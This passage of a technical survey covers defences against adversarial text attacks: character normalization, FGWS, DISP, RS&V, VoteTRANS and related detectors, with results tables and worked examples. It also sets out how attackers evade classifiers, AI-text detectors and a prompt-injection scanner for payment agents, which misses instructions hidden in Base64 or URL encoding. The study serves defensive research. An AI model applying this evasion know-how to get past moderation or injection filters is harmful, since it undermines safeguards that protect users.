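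The false positive rate is also imprecise. The test set contains a tenth of the collection's 1,087 human texts, so a rate of 1% corresponds to about one text. Teja and colleagues tested only static attacks and leave attackers who search for edits that keep the discrepancies small to future work.

Their adversarial training set contained altered AI texts but no altered human ones, and they report no false positive rate for altered human texts. If the discrepancy model was trained on similar data, it may have learned to treat any tampering as a sign of AI authorship. Shill and Nandi set a simple detector, based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, to flag 1% of clean human documents. When they inserted zero-width characters into those documents, it flagged 98.5%, and normalization brought the rate back to 1.0%. When detecting AI authorship, it is therefore safer to remove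 alterations than to count them as evidence. Hidden characters are stronger evidence in spam filtering, since few senders of ordinary mail need them in the middle of English words.

### Moderation filters with and without normalization

*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) tests a deployed filter, OpenAI's omni-moderation model, on 18,373 sentences of informal online writing in English, Korean and Vietnamese. The filter flagged 7.02% of the raw sentences and 7.63% after conversion to standard spelling. Its decision changed for 385 sentences, or 2.10%. Based on these figures, about 248 sentences must have gained a flag and about 137 must have lost one. The sentences contained ordinary slang and informal spellings rather than attacks, so 2.10% is roughly the false positive rate of a consistency test that flags every change of label. Testing only messages that the filter first passes as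 harmless would lower that rate to about 1.3%.

The benefit is larger on deliberately altered text. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) gave a Polish safety classifier a step that undoes character tricks, without retraining the classifier. On adversarial text, macro F1, the average F1 over the classifier's five categories, rose by 6.9 percentage points, and the alterations flipped two-thirds fewer predictions.

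Comparable before-and-after figures for prompt-injection filters are harder to find. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for AI agents that make payments. It detects instructions hidden with look-alike letters, zero-width characters or full-width letters, but misses those in Base64 or URL encoding, which must be decoded before the scan. In its strict setting, the scanner flagged 12% of a small, varied set of harmless texts, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 23.8%. The scanner's rules, not normalization, caused these false alarms, which clustered on Hebrew instructions, code that mentions payments and numbered tutorials.

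### What normalization damages

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC "blindly" to arbitrary text. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, for example. The Consortium's *Normalization* page recommends NFC for general text and reserves NFKC for restricted uses such as identifiers. Deleting invisible characters is harmless in most English text but can change the meaning of words in other languages. A Persian word that means "a letter" contains a zero-width non-joiner, and without it the word means "names of". Stripping accents, which *DeBERTa-ConPara* also does, turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already) and the surname Müller into Muller. *NormDetect* adds that a mapping table applied unconditionally also rewrites characters in URLs and code.

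Spelling correctors do similar damage to words outside their vocabulary. When the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues was set to replace unknown words with "a", it overwrote correctly spelled names, which lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It could easily overwrite dialect words like the Scots "bairn" (child) too. Stylised letters are also common in innocent messages. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on language corpora, discusses how people use the look of letters and symbols to build brands and identities online. A system can deliver the original message and use the normalized copy only for classification, so the recipient sees undamaged text, but the classifier still receives the damaged copy.

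Normalization does almost nothing when every character is ordinary and every word is spelled correctly. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in their documents with synonyms, Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, caught 30% of AI texts, down from 74%. Normalizing the attacked texts barely changed their character-level similarity to the originals, which was 0.689 before and 0.688 after, on a scale where 1 means identical. For texts that a paraphrasing model had fluently reworded, the similarity was 0.504 both before and after normalization.

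## Replacing rare words with common synonyms

Normalization leaves synonym substitutions in place, so the defender needs another way to guess which words the attacker inserted. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) use word rarity in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, which they presented at the EACL language-processing conference in 2021. Their detector, FGWS, replaces uncommon words with common ones of similar meaning and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original label falls sharply.

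### Attacks tend to insert rarer words

Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with four methods: PWWS, a genetic attack, and two simple baselines. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and changes single words in them until the label flips. Both baselines pick words to replace at random. The "random" baseline inserts any WordNet synonym, while the "prioritized" baseline inserts the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence in the true label.

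For each swap, the researchers counted how often the original word and its replacement occur in the classifier's training texts, and took the natural logarithm of each count. For PWWS on IMDb reviews, the mean was 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for the replacements, which is like replacing a word that occurs about 1,000 times with one that occurs about 80 times. The effect size, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, was 1.0, and statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large. The table also covers SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews.

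| Texts | Attack | Mean log frequency, original words | Mean log frequency, substitutes | Effect size | Effect size, ignoring substitutes absent from the training texts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
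| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

On SST-2, much of the effect comes from words that don't appear in the classifier's training data, and the drop is modest among words that do.

The random baseline shows the largest drop in both collections, even though it doesn't use the classifier. Much of the signal must therefore come from the thesaurus. Most words in a text are common, and most of the synonyms WordNet lists for a common word are rarer. An attacker who takes substitutes from another source may not cause the same drop.

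Rare words also seem to help the attacker. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly swapped words in IMDb reviews, with some swaps lowering the average word frequency and others raising it. Their classifiers were less accurate on the reviews with rarer words, which fits the idea that a classifier learns little about words that are rare in its training data.

### The algorithm

Write φ(w) for the log frequency of the word w in the classifier's training texts. FGWS processes a text X as follows:

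1. Select every word x in X with φ(x) < δ, where δ is a frequency threshold.
2. For each selected word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. K is 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2, the average number of WordNet synonyms per word.
3. Take the candidate x′ with the highest frequency, and substitute it if φ(x′) > φ(x).
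4. Classify the new text X′. If y is the label that the classifier gave to X, flag X as adversarial when f(X)ᵧ − f(X′)ᵧ > γ.

This is a consistency test in which the distance is the drop in the probability of the label predicted for the original text. The defender doesn't train a new model but needs the word counts from the training texts.

Raising the threshold δ lets FGWS replace more of the attacker's words, but also more of the original writer's. Mozes and colleagues tried eleven values of δ, spaced ten percentiles apart from the lowest to the highest frequency of the replaceable words, and kept the one that best detected the prioritized attack on a validation set. They set the other threshold, γ, so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. On the test sets, it stayed within that limit for IMdb reviews, flagging 9.3% of the clean ones, but slightly exceeded it for SST-2,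 flagging 11.4%.

Setting γ requires no adversarial examples, but choosing δ does. Yoo and colleagues therefore list FGWS among the detectors that need attack data for validation, while Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, class it as data-free. Neither description is wrong, because δ is the only part of FGWS that is set using attacks. The choice of attack may still matter, since δ was chosen using the prioritized attack, which FGWS later detected best.

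### A film review, attacked and restored

RoBERTa classifies the SST-2 sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", RoBERTa classifies the sentence as negative with 56.3% confidence.

FGWS replaces the two rare words with their most frequent candidates, which happen to be the originals, "smart" and "sweet". The classifier returns to 99.9% positive and 0.1% negative. FGWS measures the fall in confidence for the label the classifier gave the attacked sentence, which was negative, so the fall is 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562. FGWS flags the sentence if γ is below 0.562.

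FGWS can restore the original prediction without recovering the original word. In "first good then bothersome", the genetic attack changed "bothersome" to "galling", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive, with 88.7% confidence. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying". Confidence in "positive" fell by 80 percentage points to 8.7%, so the classifier predicted negative again.

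PWWS chose both substitutes in the comedy sentence using the wrong senses of the original words. "Smart" can mean cheeky and "sweet" can describe a smell, but a word like "odoriferous" doesn't suit a comedy, so the attacked sentence is a doubtful adversarial example. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that such cases are the norm. They asked people to judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, and estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. If they are right, the scores reported for detectors like FGWS come largely from texts that a careful attacker would not send.

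### DISP, a detector trained on attacks

Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP, the best earlier detector of altered words they knew of. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, which uses two BERT models. The first uses context to label each word as altered or unaltered. The second masks each suspect word, estimates a vector for the missing word from the two words on either side, and looks up the real word with the closest vector. The target classifier then classifies the repaired text.

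Zhou and colleagues trained the word-spotting model on a random mixture of misspellings and word swaps, so DISP can handle both, whereas FGWS addresses only whole-word substitutions. However, a defender using DISP needs examples of attacks and has to train and run two more neural networks.

DISP located misspellings far better than swapped words. When the attacker replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours, DISP found 55% of the replacements in SST-2 and only 21% in IMDb. About four in five of the words it marked in IMDb had not been changed. Accuracy on the attacked IMDb reviews still rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% on clean reviews. The attack was weak because Zhou and colleagues tried 50 random alterations of each text and kept one that changed the prediction, if any did. A long review also contains many other cues to its label, so repairing a few words may be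 enough.

Repairs can further distort a short text that has several errors. In one positive review, DISP changed the misspelling "funtny" to "silly", and the classifier then labelled the review negative. In the comedy sentence, DISP changed "a" to "the" and "impertinent" to "little" but left "odoriferous" unchanged. The classifier again labelled the sentence positive, with 79.3% confidence. Its confidence in "negative" fell by 0.356, less than with FGWS.

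### Results against RoBERTa

The next table gives the main comparison in percentages, with the false positive rate in brackets after each detection rate. The accuracy columns cover the whole attacked test set, including texts on which the attack failed, so the baseline for the restored accuracy is the accuracy before any transformation. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text was 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2.

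| Texts | Attack | Flagged by FGWS | Flagged by DISP | Accuracy under attack | Restored by FGWS | Restored by DISP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb | Random | 83.5 (9.3) | 63.6 (9.4) | 87.3 | 91.0 | 89.2 |
| IMDb | Prioritized | 92.0 (9.3) | 87.8 (9.4) | 41.5 | 85.9 | 81.0 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 81.5 (9.3) | 70.4 (9.4) | 47.7 | 80.6 | 74.1 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 76.4 (9.3) | 66.2 (9.4) | 41.0 | 75.4 | 68.7 |
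| SST-2 | Random | 61.3 (11.4) | 66.2 (11.9) | 87.2 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritized | 74.7 (11.4) | 69.1 (11.9) | 68.9 | 84.8 | 80.8 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 57.0 (11.4) | 57.2 (11.9) | 40.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 65.6 (11.4) | 59.6 (11.9) | 57.4 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

On IMDb, a simple word count outperformed two trained networks under every attack. On SST-2, the detectors performed much more similarly, and neither was good. FGWS detected 57.0% of the genetic attacks there while flagging 11.4% of clean sentences, and it restored only about two-fifths of the accuracy lost to the attack.

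Length probably explains part of the gap. According to Zhou and colleagues, the average IMDb review has 262 words and the average SST-2 sentence has 19. If FGWS wrongly replaces two words in a 19-word sentence, it may remove most of the evidence for the label. The frequency signal is also weaker on SST-2 when the attacker's word occurs in the training texts.

A false positive rate of about 10% is too high for most filters, so Mozes and colleagues repeated the test with γ set for rates of 1% and 5%. Across the four attacks and both settings, FGWS caught 33.6% to 90.0% of the adversarial texts on IMDb and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2. They consider this a useful share without too many false alarms. At the 1% setting, about two in three adversarial texts from the harder attacks go undetected.

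The researchers also tested whether frequency matters by comparing FGWS with a naive version that replaces only words that never occur in the training texts, picking a related word at random. The genetic attack had reduced a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDb to 1.2%. The naive version raised it to 10.9%, and FGWS to 54.9%. Since the two methods differ both in which words they replace and in how they choose replacements, the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

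### Damage to clean text

Replacing the rare words in clean text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. These losses are small compared with the false positive rates because confidence can fall by more than γ, producing a false positive, without a change of label. When labels do change, some wrong predictions become right and offset some of the new errors.

Replacement most obviously damages names and technical terms. One clean SST-2 sentence describes "a tony hawk skating video" set to techno. FGWS changed the name of Tony Hawk, the skateboarder, to "kevin pitch" and "techno" to "music". The classifier's prediction went from 83.6% negative to 65.7% positive, so confidence in the original label fell by 0.493 and FGWS wrongly flagged the sentence as adversarial. FGWS also changed "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" to "i disagree recommend this dvd"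 in an IMDb review, and the prediction went from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative. Such errors probably come from using GloVe neighbours, which are words that appear in similar contexts and may not be synonyms.

The same substitutions would do more harm in specialised writing, which IMDb and SST-2 do not cover. Legitimate medical or legal messages contain many words that are rare in a general training set, and most of those words have no common synonym.

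### Attacks without rare words

FGWS fails when the attacker's words are common enough to stay above δ. The genetic attack flipped the classifier's prediction on one IMDb review by changing "old" to "ancient". This lowered the word's log frequency from 8.03 to 5.06, or from about 3,000 occurrences to about 160, but that was still above δ, so FGWS left the review unchanged and the score was zero. In an SST-2 sentence about "special anime magic", PWWS changed "magic" to "deception", "hard" to "laborious" and "resist" to "hold". FGWS kept all three substitutions and replaced "unmistakable", which the attack had not changed, with "subtle". This raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong label from 84.4% to 97.8%.

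An attacker who knew this could restrict the search to substitutes as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and report that it substantially weakened the attacks, because fewer candidates remained for each word. They published no figures and left the question to future work. If they are right, FGWS would be useful even against attackers who avoid rare words, because those attackers would succeed much less often. But the attacks they restricted date from 2018 and 2019 and take their substitutes from synonym lists or word vectors. A language model can suggest many more substitutes that are common and fit the sentence.

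BAE, an attack from 2020, works in this way, taking its substitutes from BERT's predictions as BERT-Attack does. Yoo and colleagues included it in their 2022 benchmark, along with a version of TextFooler that enforces stricter similarity to the original text. With a BERT classifier and a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught these percentages of successful attacks:

| Attack | IMDb | AG News (four news topics) | SST-2 |
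|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PWWS | 88.2 | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| TextFooler | 84.6 | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| TextFooler, stricter similarity | 72.6 | 63.8 | too few successes |
| BAE | 62.1 | 64.3 | 34.7 |

FGWS performed well against PWWS, one of the attacks its designers had studied, and much worse against BAE. These figures may overstate its performance, because Yoo and colleagues tuned δ separately for each attack, which a defender cannot do for an unseen attack. Their detector, which uses the classifier's internal features, caught 93.8% of the BAE attacks on IMDb. The BAE texts were therefore detectable, but word frequency was a poor way to detect them.

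In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) tested FGWS in conditions closer to a defender's real position, tuning δ on PWWS and then keeping it fixed for other attacks. With a smaller relative of BERT as the target, FGWS caught 82.7% of PWWS attacks on IMDb but only about half of the BAE attacks there. It caught 44.0% of BAE attacks on AG News and 18.5% on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Mosca and colleagues attribute the decline to BAE's use of context when choosing words.

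All of these were static attacks. More recently, *RedHerring Attack* (2025) introduced a word-level attack that targets detection models themselves.

Results from Lu and colleagues give some support to FGWS. They ran six attacks against three kinds of classifier, and the average word frequency fell in 91% of the adversarial texts and rose in only 8%. However, all six attacks use synonym databases or word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, so the result does not extend to BAE. The signal was slightly stronger for pairs of neighbouring words, whose average frequency fell in 93.5% of the texts and rose in 3.9%. In one review, an attack changed "impressed by" to "stunning by". "Stunning" is the more common word in the training texts, with 22 occurrences against 6, but the pair "stunning by" never occurs there. FGWS looks up words one at a time, so it would have no basis for selecting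 "stunning".

### Human attackers

People choose substitute words differently from attack programs. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers swapped words in film reviews and flipped the classifier's label in about half of cases. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin analysed these swaps in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), keeping only reviews whose sentiment other crowdworkers judged unchanged.

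The human attackers' substitutes were slightly rarer than the original words, with a mean drop in log frequency of 0.6 and an effect size of 0.2. TextFooler's substitutes had a mean drop of 2.5 and an effect size of 0.8. On average, a human attacker's word was a little over half as common as the one it replaced, and TextFooler's was about a twelfth as common.

The swaps also vary widely around these averages. The standard deviation was 3.1 for the human swaps, 4.0 for BAE and 2.6 for TextFooler. BAE's mean drop was 2.0, not far below TextFooler's, even though FGWS detects BAE much less often. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 42% of human swaps and 31% of BAE's inserted a more common word than the original, compared with 17% of TextFooler's. Frequencies alone do not give a detection rate, but FGWS would probably miss many of the human swaps.

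The human data are limited to 170 film reviews altered by 43 people, who saw the influential words highlighted on screen. They averaged 10.9 classifier queries per successfully altered review, while one of the automated attacks needed about 140,000. Their substitutes were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every automated attack tested except the genetic one. This agrees with the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, where a stricter similarity requirement made TextFooler harder for FGWS to detect. Attackers who take more care to preserve meaning may well leave a weaker frequency signal, even if they aren't trying to avoid it.

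## Substituting synonyms at random and voting

FGWS always replaces a rare word with its most frequent synonym, so an attacker can predict what it will do. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) introduces RS&V, which chooses both the words to replace and their synonyms at random. It makes 25 altered copies of each text and compares the classifier's combined prediction for the copies with its prediction for the original.

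### Breaking up the attacker's combination

Wang and colleagues reasoned that the word swaps in a synonym substitution attack depend on one another, because the attacker picks each one with the earlier ones already in place. Changing some of the words at random should then break the combination. To test this, they used TextFooler to attack Word-CNN, a small network that picks up short sequences of words, on 1,000 items from AG News. They then replaced random words with an "unknown word" marker. With 40% of the words masked, Word-CNN still labelled over 90% of the clean items and half of the attacked items correctly. Using random synonyms instead of the marker restored the correct label for more of the attacked items and caused fewer errors on the clean ones.

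This shows that random changes undo many attacks, but not that the attacker's swaps work only in combination. Masking 40% of the words also removes about 40% of the swaps, which may be enough to undo the attack if the attacked text lies close to the decision boundary. A direct test would change only the words the attacker left alone. The difference matters because an attacker can push a text further past the boundary, as Sharma and Chen did with images.

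### The algorithm

RS&V processes a text of n words as follows:

1. Exclude the most frequent words in the training data (the top 2% for AG News). Replacing words like "the" harms clean predictions and does nothing to undo an attack.
2. Pick n·p of the remaining words at random, where p is the substitution rate, and replace each with a random synonym. The synonyms come from WordNet and from word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together.
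3. Repeat step 2 on the original text until there are k copies.
4. Classify the copies and add up their logits for each category. The category with the highest total is the voted label.
5. Flag the text if the voted label differs from the label of the original text, and return the voted label as the repair.

In an invented example, a spammer changes "Claim your free prize before midnight" to "Collect your complimentary prize before midnight". The filter computes a logit of 0.4 for spam and 1.1 for ordinary mail, so it passes the message. RS&V then makes five copies with two words replaced in each:

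| Copy | Spam logit | Ordinary logit | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claim your free prize before midnight | 2.8 | 0.2 | Spam |
| Gather your complimentary award before midnight | 0.7 | 1.0 | Ordinary |
| Collect your free trophy before midnight | 2.0 | 0.5 | Spam |
| Collect your complimentary award before nightfall | 0.5 | 1.2 | Ordinary |
| Gather your gratis prize before midnight | 0.6 | 0.9 | Ordinary |
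| Total | 6.6 | 3.8 | Spam |

The voted label is spam, so RS&V flags the message. It would have missed the message if it had counted labels, because the filter still classifies three of the five copies as ordinary. Adding logits gives more weight to the copies that the filter classifies confidently.

RS&V has no threshold τ. It flags every change of label and nothing else, so a defender has no simple setting for lowering the false positive rate.

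### Results against static attacks

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts each from AG News, IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics and an average of 32 words per text. They used PWWS, TextFooler, the genetic attack, a particle swarm search, and HLA, which needs only the classifier's label. The table gives percentages averaged over the five attacks. They measured accuracy after each detector had corrected the texts it flagged.

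| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FGWS | Accuracy, RS&V | F1, FGWS | F1, RS&V |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AG News | Word-CNN | 36.8 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 83.1 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | Word-CNN | 5.7 | 68.9 | 80.3 | 86.3 | 94.5 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 22.3 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Word-CNN | 4.2 | 45.6 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 92.8 |
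| Yahoo! Answers | RoBERTa | 26.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

BERT gave similar results, and DISP averaged below FGWS in every setting. RS&V had little effect on accuracy on clean text, which fell by at most 0.9 percentage points and rose by at most 1.3.

Wang and colleagues report F1 but no false positive rate. RS&V's F1 was 94.8% against TextFooler on AG News with Word-CNN. If half of the test texts were clean, RS&V must have caught at least 90% of the attacks and flagged at most 11% of the clean texts. Its false positive rate could therefore have been as high as the one Mozes and colleagues allowed for FGWS.

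The choice of attacks also favours RS&V, which draws on the same kinds of synonym source as PWWS and TextFooler and so has a fair chance of picking the original word. Wang and colleagues did not test BAE or BERT-Attack, which choose substitutes by context.

RS&V can correct a label without restoring the original words or even producing sensible English. TextFooler changed a news item about a browser flaw so that Word-CNN labelled it world news with 54.2% confidence. One of RS&V's copies contained the phrase "a security flaw that blue users at risk", but the vote still restored the label science and technology, with 93.6% confidence.

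Wang and colleagues varied the settings on AG News with Word-CNN and TextFooler, and averaged five runs. Accuracy on both clean and attacked text was lowest with a single copy, rose as the number of copies, k, increased, and levelled off at about ten, so the 25 copies in the main experiments were more than this test showed were needed. Accuracy on attacked text also rose with the substitution rate, p, up to 60%, while accuracy on clean text fell only slightly. The researchers used 60% for AG News and Yahoo! Answers and 80% for the longer IMDB reviews. Choosing p this way requires attacked texts, as does choosing δ for FGWS.

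### Attackers who can query the detector

Wang and colleagues then let the attacks query the classifier and detector together, using AG News and Word-CNN. The next table compares the resulting percentage accuracy with the static results.

| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, queried | RS&V, static | RS&V, queried |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Genetic | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
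| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Particle swarm | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 24.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

(For TextFooler without a defence, the published results give 24.8% in one place and 34.8% in another. One is probably a misprint, since the other four attacks have matching figures.)

FGWS kept only about a quarter of its benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks adapted by using common words. Using common words had weakened the attacks in preliminary tests by Mozes and colleagues, but here the attacks still reduced average accuracy to 47.6%, not far above the 36.8% with no defence.

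RS&V lost only 1.2 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues credit its randomness, which they think makes good substitutions harder for the attacker to find. Attacks such as TextFooler compare candidates by small differences in score, and with RS&V these differences depend partly on which synonyms the detector draws. The attacker may reject a good substitute after an unlucky draw, or stop at a text that passed by luck and will fail the next time.

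Wang and colleagues do not report an attack that averaged over repeated queries to reduce this noise, so the result may overstate the robustness of RS&V. The HLA row gives some reason to suspect this. An attacker with access to the detector can always fall back on the text from the static attack, yet HLA did slightly worse with access than without it. The difference of 1.3 points could be chance in a sample of 1,000, but HLA evidently gained nothing from its queries. An earlier randomized defense, the one-bit filter of Xu and colleagues, also failed far more often once the attacker prepared for several cutoffs.

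Averaging by repeating each of TextFooler's roughly 1,134 queries per IMDB review 20 times would take about 22,700 queries, or 567,000 classifications with 25 copies per query. An attacker who can run the classifier privately could do this for a valuable message, but one who must use a service that limits requests probably could not. Randomized smoothing uses a similar vote but adds a proof that holds whatever search the attacker runs.

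### Changing one word at a time

*CheckHARD* (2022) and *VoteTRANS* (2023) replace one word at a time and compare the predicted labels, so a defender can use them with a classifier that does not reveal its probabilities. In *VoteTRANS*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues observed that an attacker usually tries many altered texts before one fools the classifier, so the classifier tends to label texts close to an adversarial one correctly. In one news item, the PWWS attack changed "test wireless" to "tryout radiocommunication", and the predicted label changed from science and technology to business. The classifier still labelled the item correctly when the phrase was "tryout wireless" or "tryout radio".

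VoteTRANS takes its substitute words from an existing attack program, which Nguyen-Son and colleagues call the auxiliary attack. For each word, the detector makes a set of copies of the text that differ only in that word, and takes the majority label of the set. It flags the text as soon as one set's majority label differs from the original label or the vote is tied. The defender can also add support models, which are other classifiers for the same task whose labels for every copy are counted along with the target's.

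The next table shows results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with RoBERTa as the support model. VoteTRANS used the same attack program as the attacker. The approximate false positive rates are calculated from the F1 scores and true positive rates that Nguyen-Son and colleagues report for test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts.

| Texts | Attack | Caught by FGWS | False positives, FGWS | Caught by VoteTRANS | False positives, VoteTRANS |
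|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB | PWWS | 82.7% | 2% | 98.4% | 5% |
| AG News | PWWS | 84.6% | 4% | 97.6% | 7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 67.8% | 4% | 88.0% | 22% |
| IMDB | BAE | 50.2% | 3% | 100.0% | 5% |
| AG News | BAE | 44.0% | 14% | 93.2% | 24% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 18.5% | 7% | 80.8% | 24% |

VoteTRANS is clearly better on IMDB, where it caught every BAE attack with few false alarms. But on short reviews, and under BAE on AG News, it flagged more than a fifth of the clean texts. This doesn't show in the F1 scores because the extra detections raise them. Each word checked also adds a chance of a false alarm, so checking more words is not always better. On IMDB reviews with a CNN as the target, checking all the words instead of the most influential 10% raised the true positive rate from 97.6% to 98.8%, but it also raised the false positive rate from about 4% to 8%.

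A defender rarely knows which program the attacker used. When VoteTRANS used PWWS substitutes to detect BAE attacks, it still caught 99.2% of them on IMDB, but only 60.8% on Rotten Tomatoes.

The support model compensates for a poor choice of auxiliary attack. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested different auxiliary attacks for detecting PWWS attacks on AG News, with a CNN as the target. With substitutes from PWWS itself, VoteTRANS detected 94.8% of the attacks without a support model and 99.2% with RoBERTa. With substitutes from TextFooler, the rate rose from 88.0% to 98.0%. With Checklist, which only swaps in items such as names, places and numbers, it rose from 26.4% to 74.0%. Much of that last gain must come from RoBERTa labelling the text differently from the target. If the target gives every copy in a set one label and RoBERTa gives every copy another, the vote is a tie and VoteTRANS flags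 the text, even though changing the word affected neither classifier's prediction.

VoteTRANS also needs many more classifications than the 26 that RS&V uses. With about 43 words per AG News item, 11 substitutes per word and two classifiers, the maximum is about 910. Early stopping and the auxiliary attack's checks on meaning reduced the average to 216 on AG News and 1,151 on IMDB reviews. Half the texts in these test sets were attacked. Clean texts require more classifications because the detector has to check every word, so the average would be higher on ordinary traffic. When it checked only the most influential words, 12% of them on AG News and 5% on IMDB, VoteTRANS needed 32 and 61 classifications and still caught about 92% of attacks in both collections.

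Nguyen-Son and colleagues also let PWWS keep changing words after it had fooled the CNN, until the CNN was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. F1 on AG News fell to 79.2%, though only 19 attacked texts reached that threshold. In another test, PWWS had to fool both the CNN and the detector. Its success rate fell from 88.8% to 0.4% on AG News and from 100% to 4.3% on IMDB. Randomness cannot explain this result, because VoteTRANS makes the same copies every time. But the researchers tried only PWWS, which uses a fixed list of synonyms, and do not describe how they adapted its search to the detector.

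The approach fails when the original text is less stable than the attacked version. DistilBERT correctly labels the review "your children will be occupied for 72 minute" as negative, but 29 of 39 one-word changes turn it positive. After the PWWS attack rewrote it as "your child will be occupied for 72 minutes", only 1 of 42 changes altered the label. Nguyen-Son and colleagues attribute 40.7% of the detector's errors on short reviews to originals of this kind.

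### Comparing several classifiers

If a second classifier contributes so much, a defender might not need altered copies. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) runs the unaltered text through the target classifier and four others. It measures how far the target's probability for its chosen label differs from that of each other classifier, and counts how many of the four choose a different label. A small network trained on attacked texts uses these five numbers to predict whether the target is wrong. If so, the average of the other classifiers' predictions replaces the target's.

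When PWWS attacked a CNN on IMDB, SEPP raised accuracy from 22.9% to 94.0%. Simply averaging all five classifiers gave 92.6%, so the trained network added little. Accuracy on clean reviews also rose, from 88.9% to 96.6%, because the other classifiers included much stronger models. RoBERTa alone reached 96.5%, so a defender who can run it on every message might as well make it the main filter. The attacks in this comparison targeted only the CNN, so the other four classifiers look more reliable than they would if the attacker had targeted them too.

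Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, measured how often a text made to fool one classifier also fools another. Between a CNN and a recurrent network, the rate ranged from 20.3% to 54.6%. Comparing labels would miss these attacks, so Dong and colleagues also compare probabilities. If the two classifiers give category i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the detector computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

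D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

and flags the text if the labels differ or D reaches a threshold. In one attacked film review, both classifiers chose the wrong label, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.68. The divergence was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the detector flagged it.

To repair a flagged text, Dong and colleagues generate altered copies one at a time and discard any that the detector flags. They use a sequential probability ratio test to decide when they have enough. For each candidate label, the test compares the hypothesis that 96% of the copies have this label with the hypothesis that 64% do. The likelihood ratio of the second hypothesis to the first starts at 1. Each copy with the label multiplies it by 0.64/0.96, or two-thirds, and each copy without the label multiplies it by 0.36/0.04, or 9. The program accepts the label when the ratio falls to 1/9 and rejects it when the ratio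 reaches 9. Six copies are therefore enough if they all have the same label, whereas RS&V always makes 25. Stricter error limits take longer, and one news headline needed 627 attempts.

The detector caught about 82% of attacks, but around a quarter of its flags were false. The repair step gave 77% of attacked texts the correct label when the program made copies by translating the text into another language and back, and 53% when it substituted random synonyms. The difference was largest for attacks that also used translation to reword the text.

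Dong and colleagues also modified an attack called TextBugger to lower the divergence while it searched for an error. Against the CNN and the recurrent network together, it succeeded on 1.6% of news items, 6.5% of IMDB reviews and 28.4% of short reviews. When they paired the recurrent network with a variant that processes the text in both directions, success on IMDB rose to 43.8%, probably because the two networks are so similar that they make many of the same mistakes.

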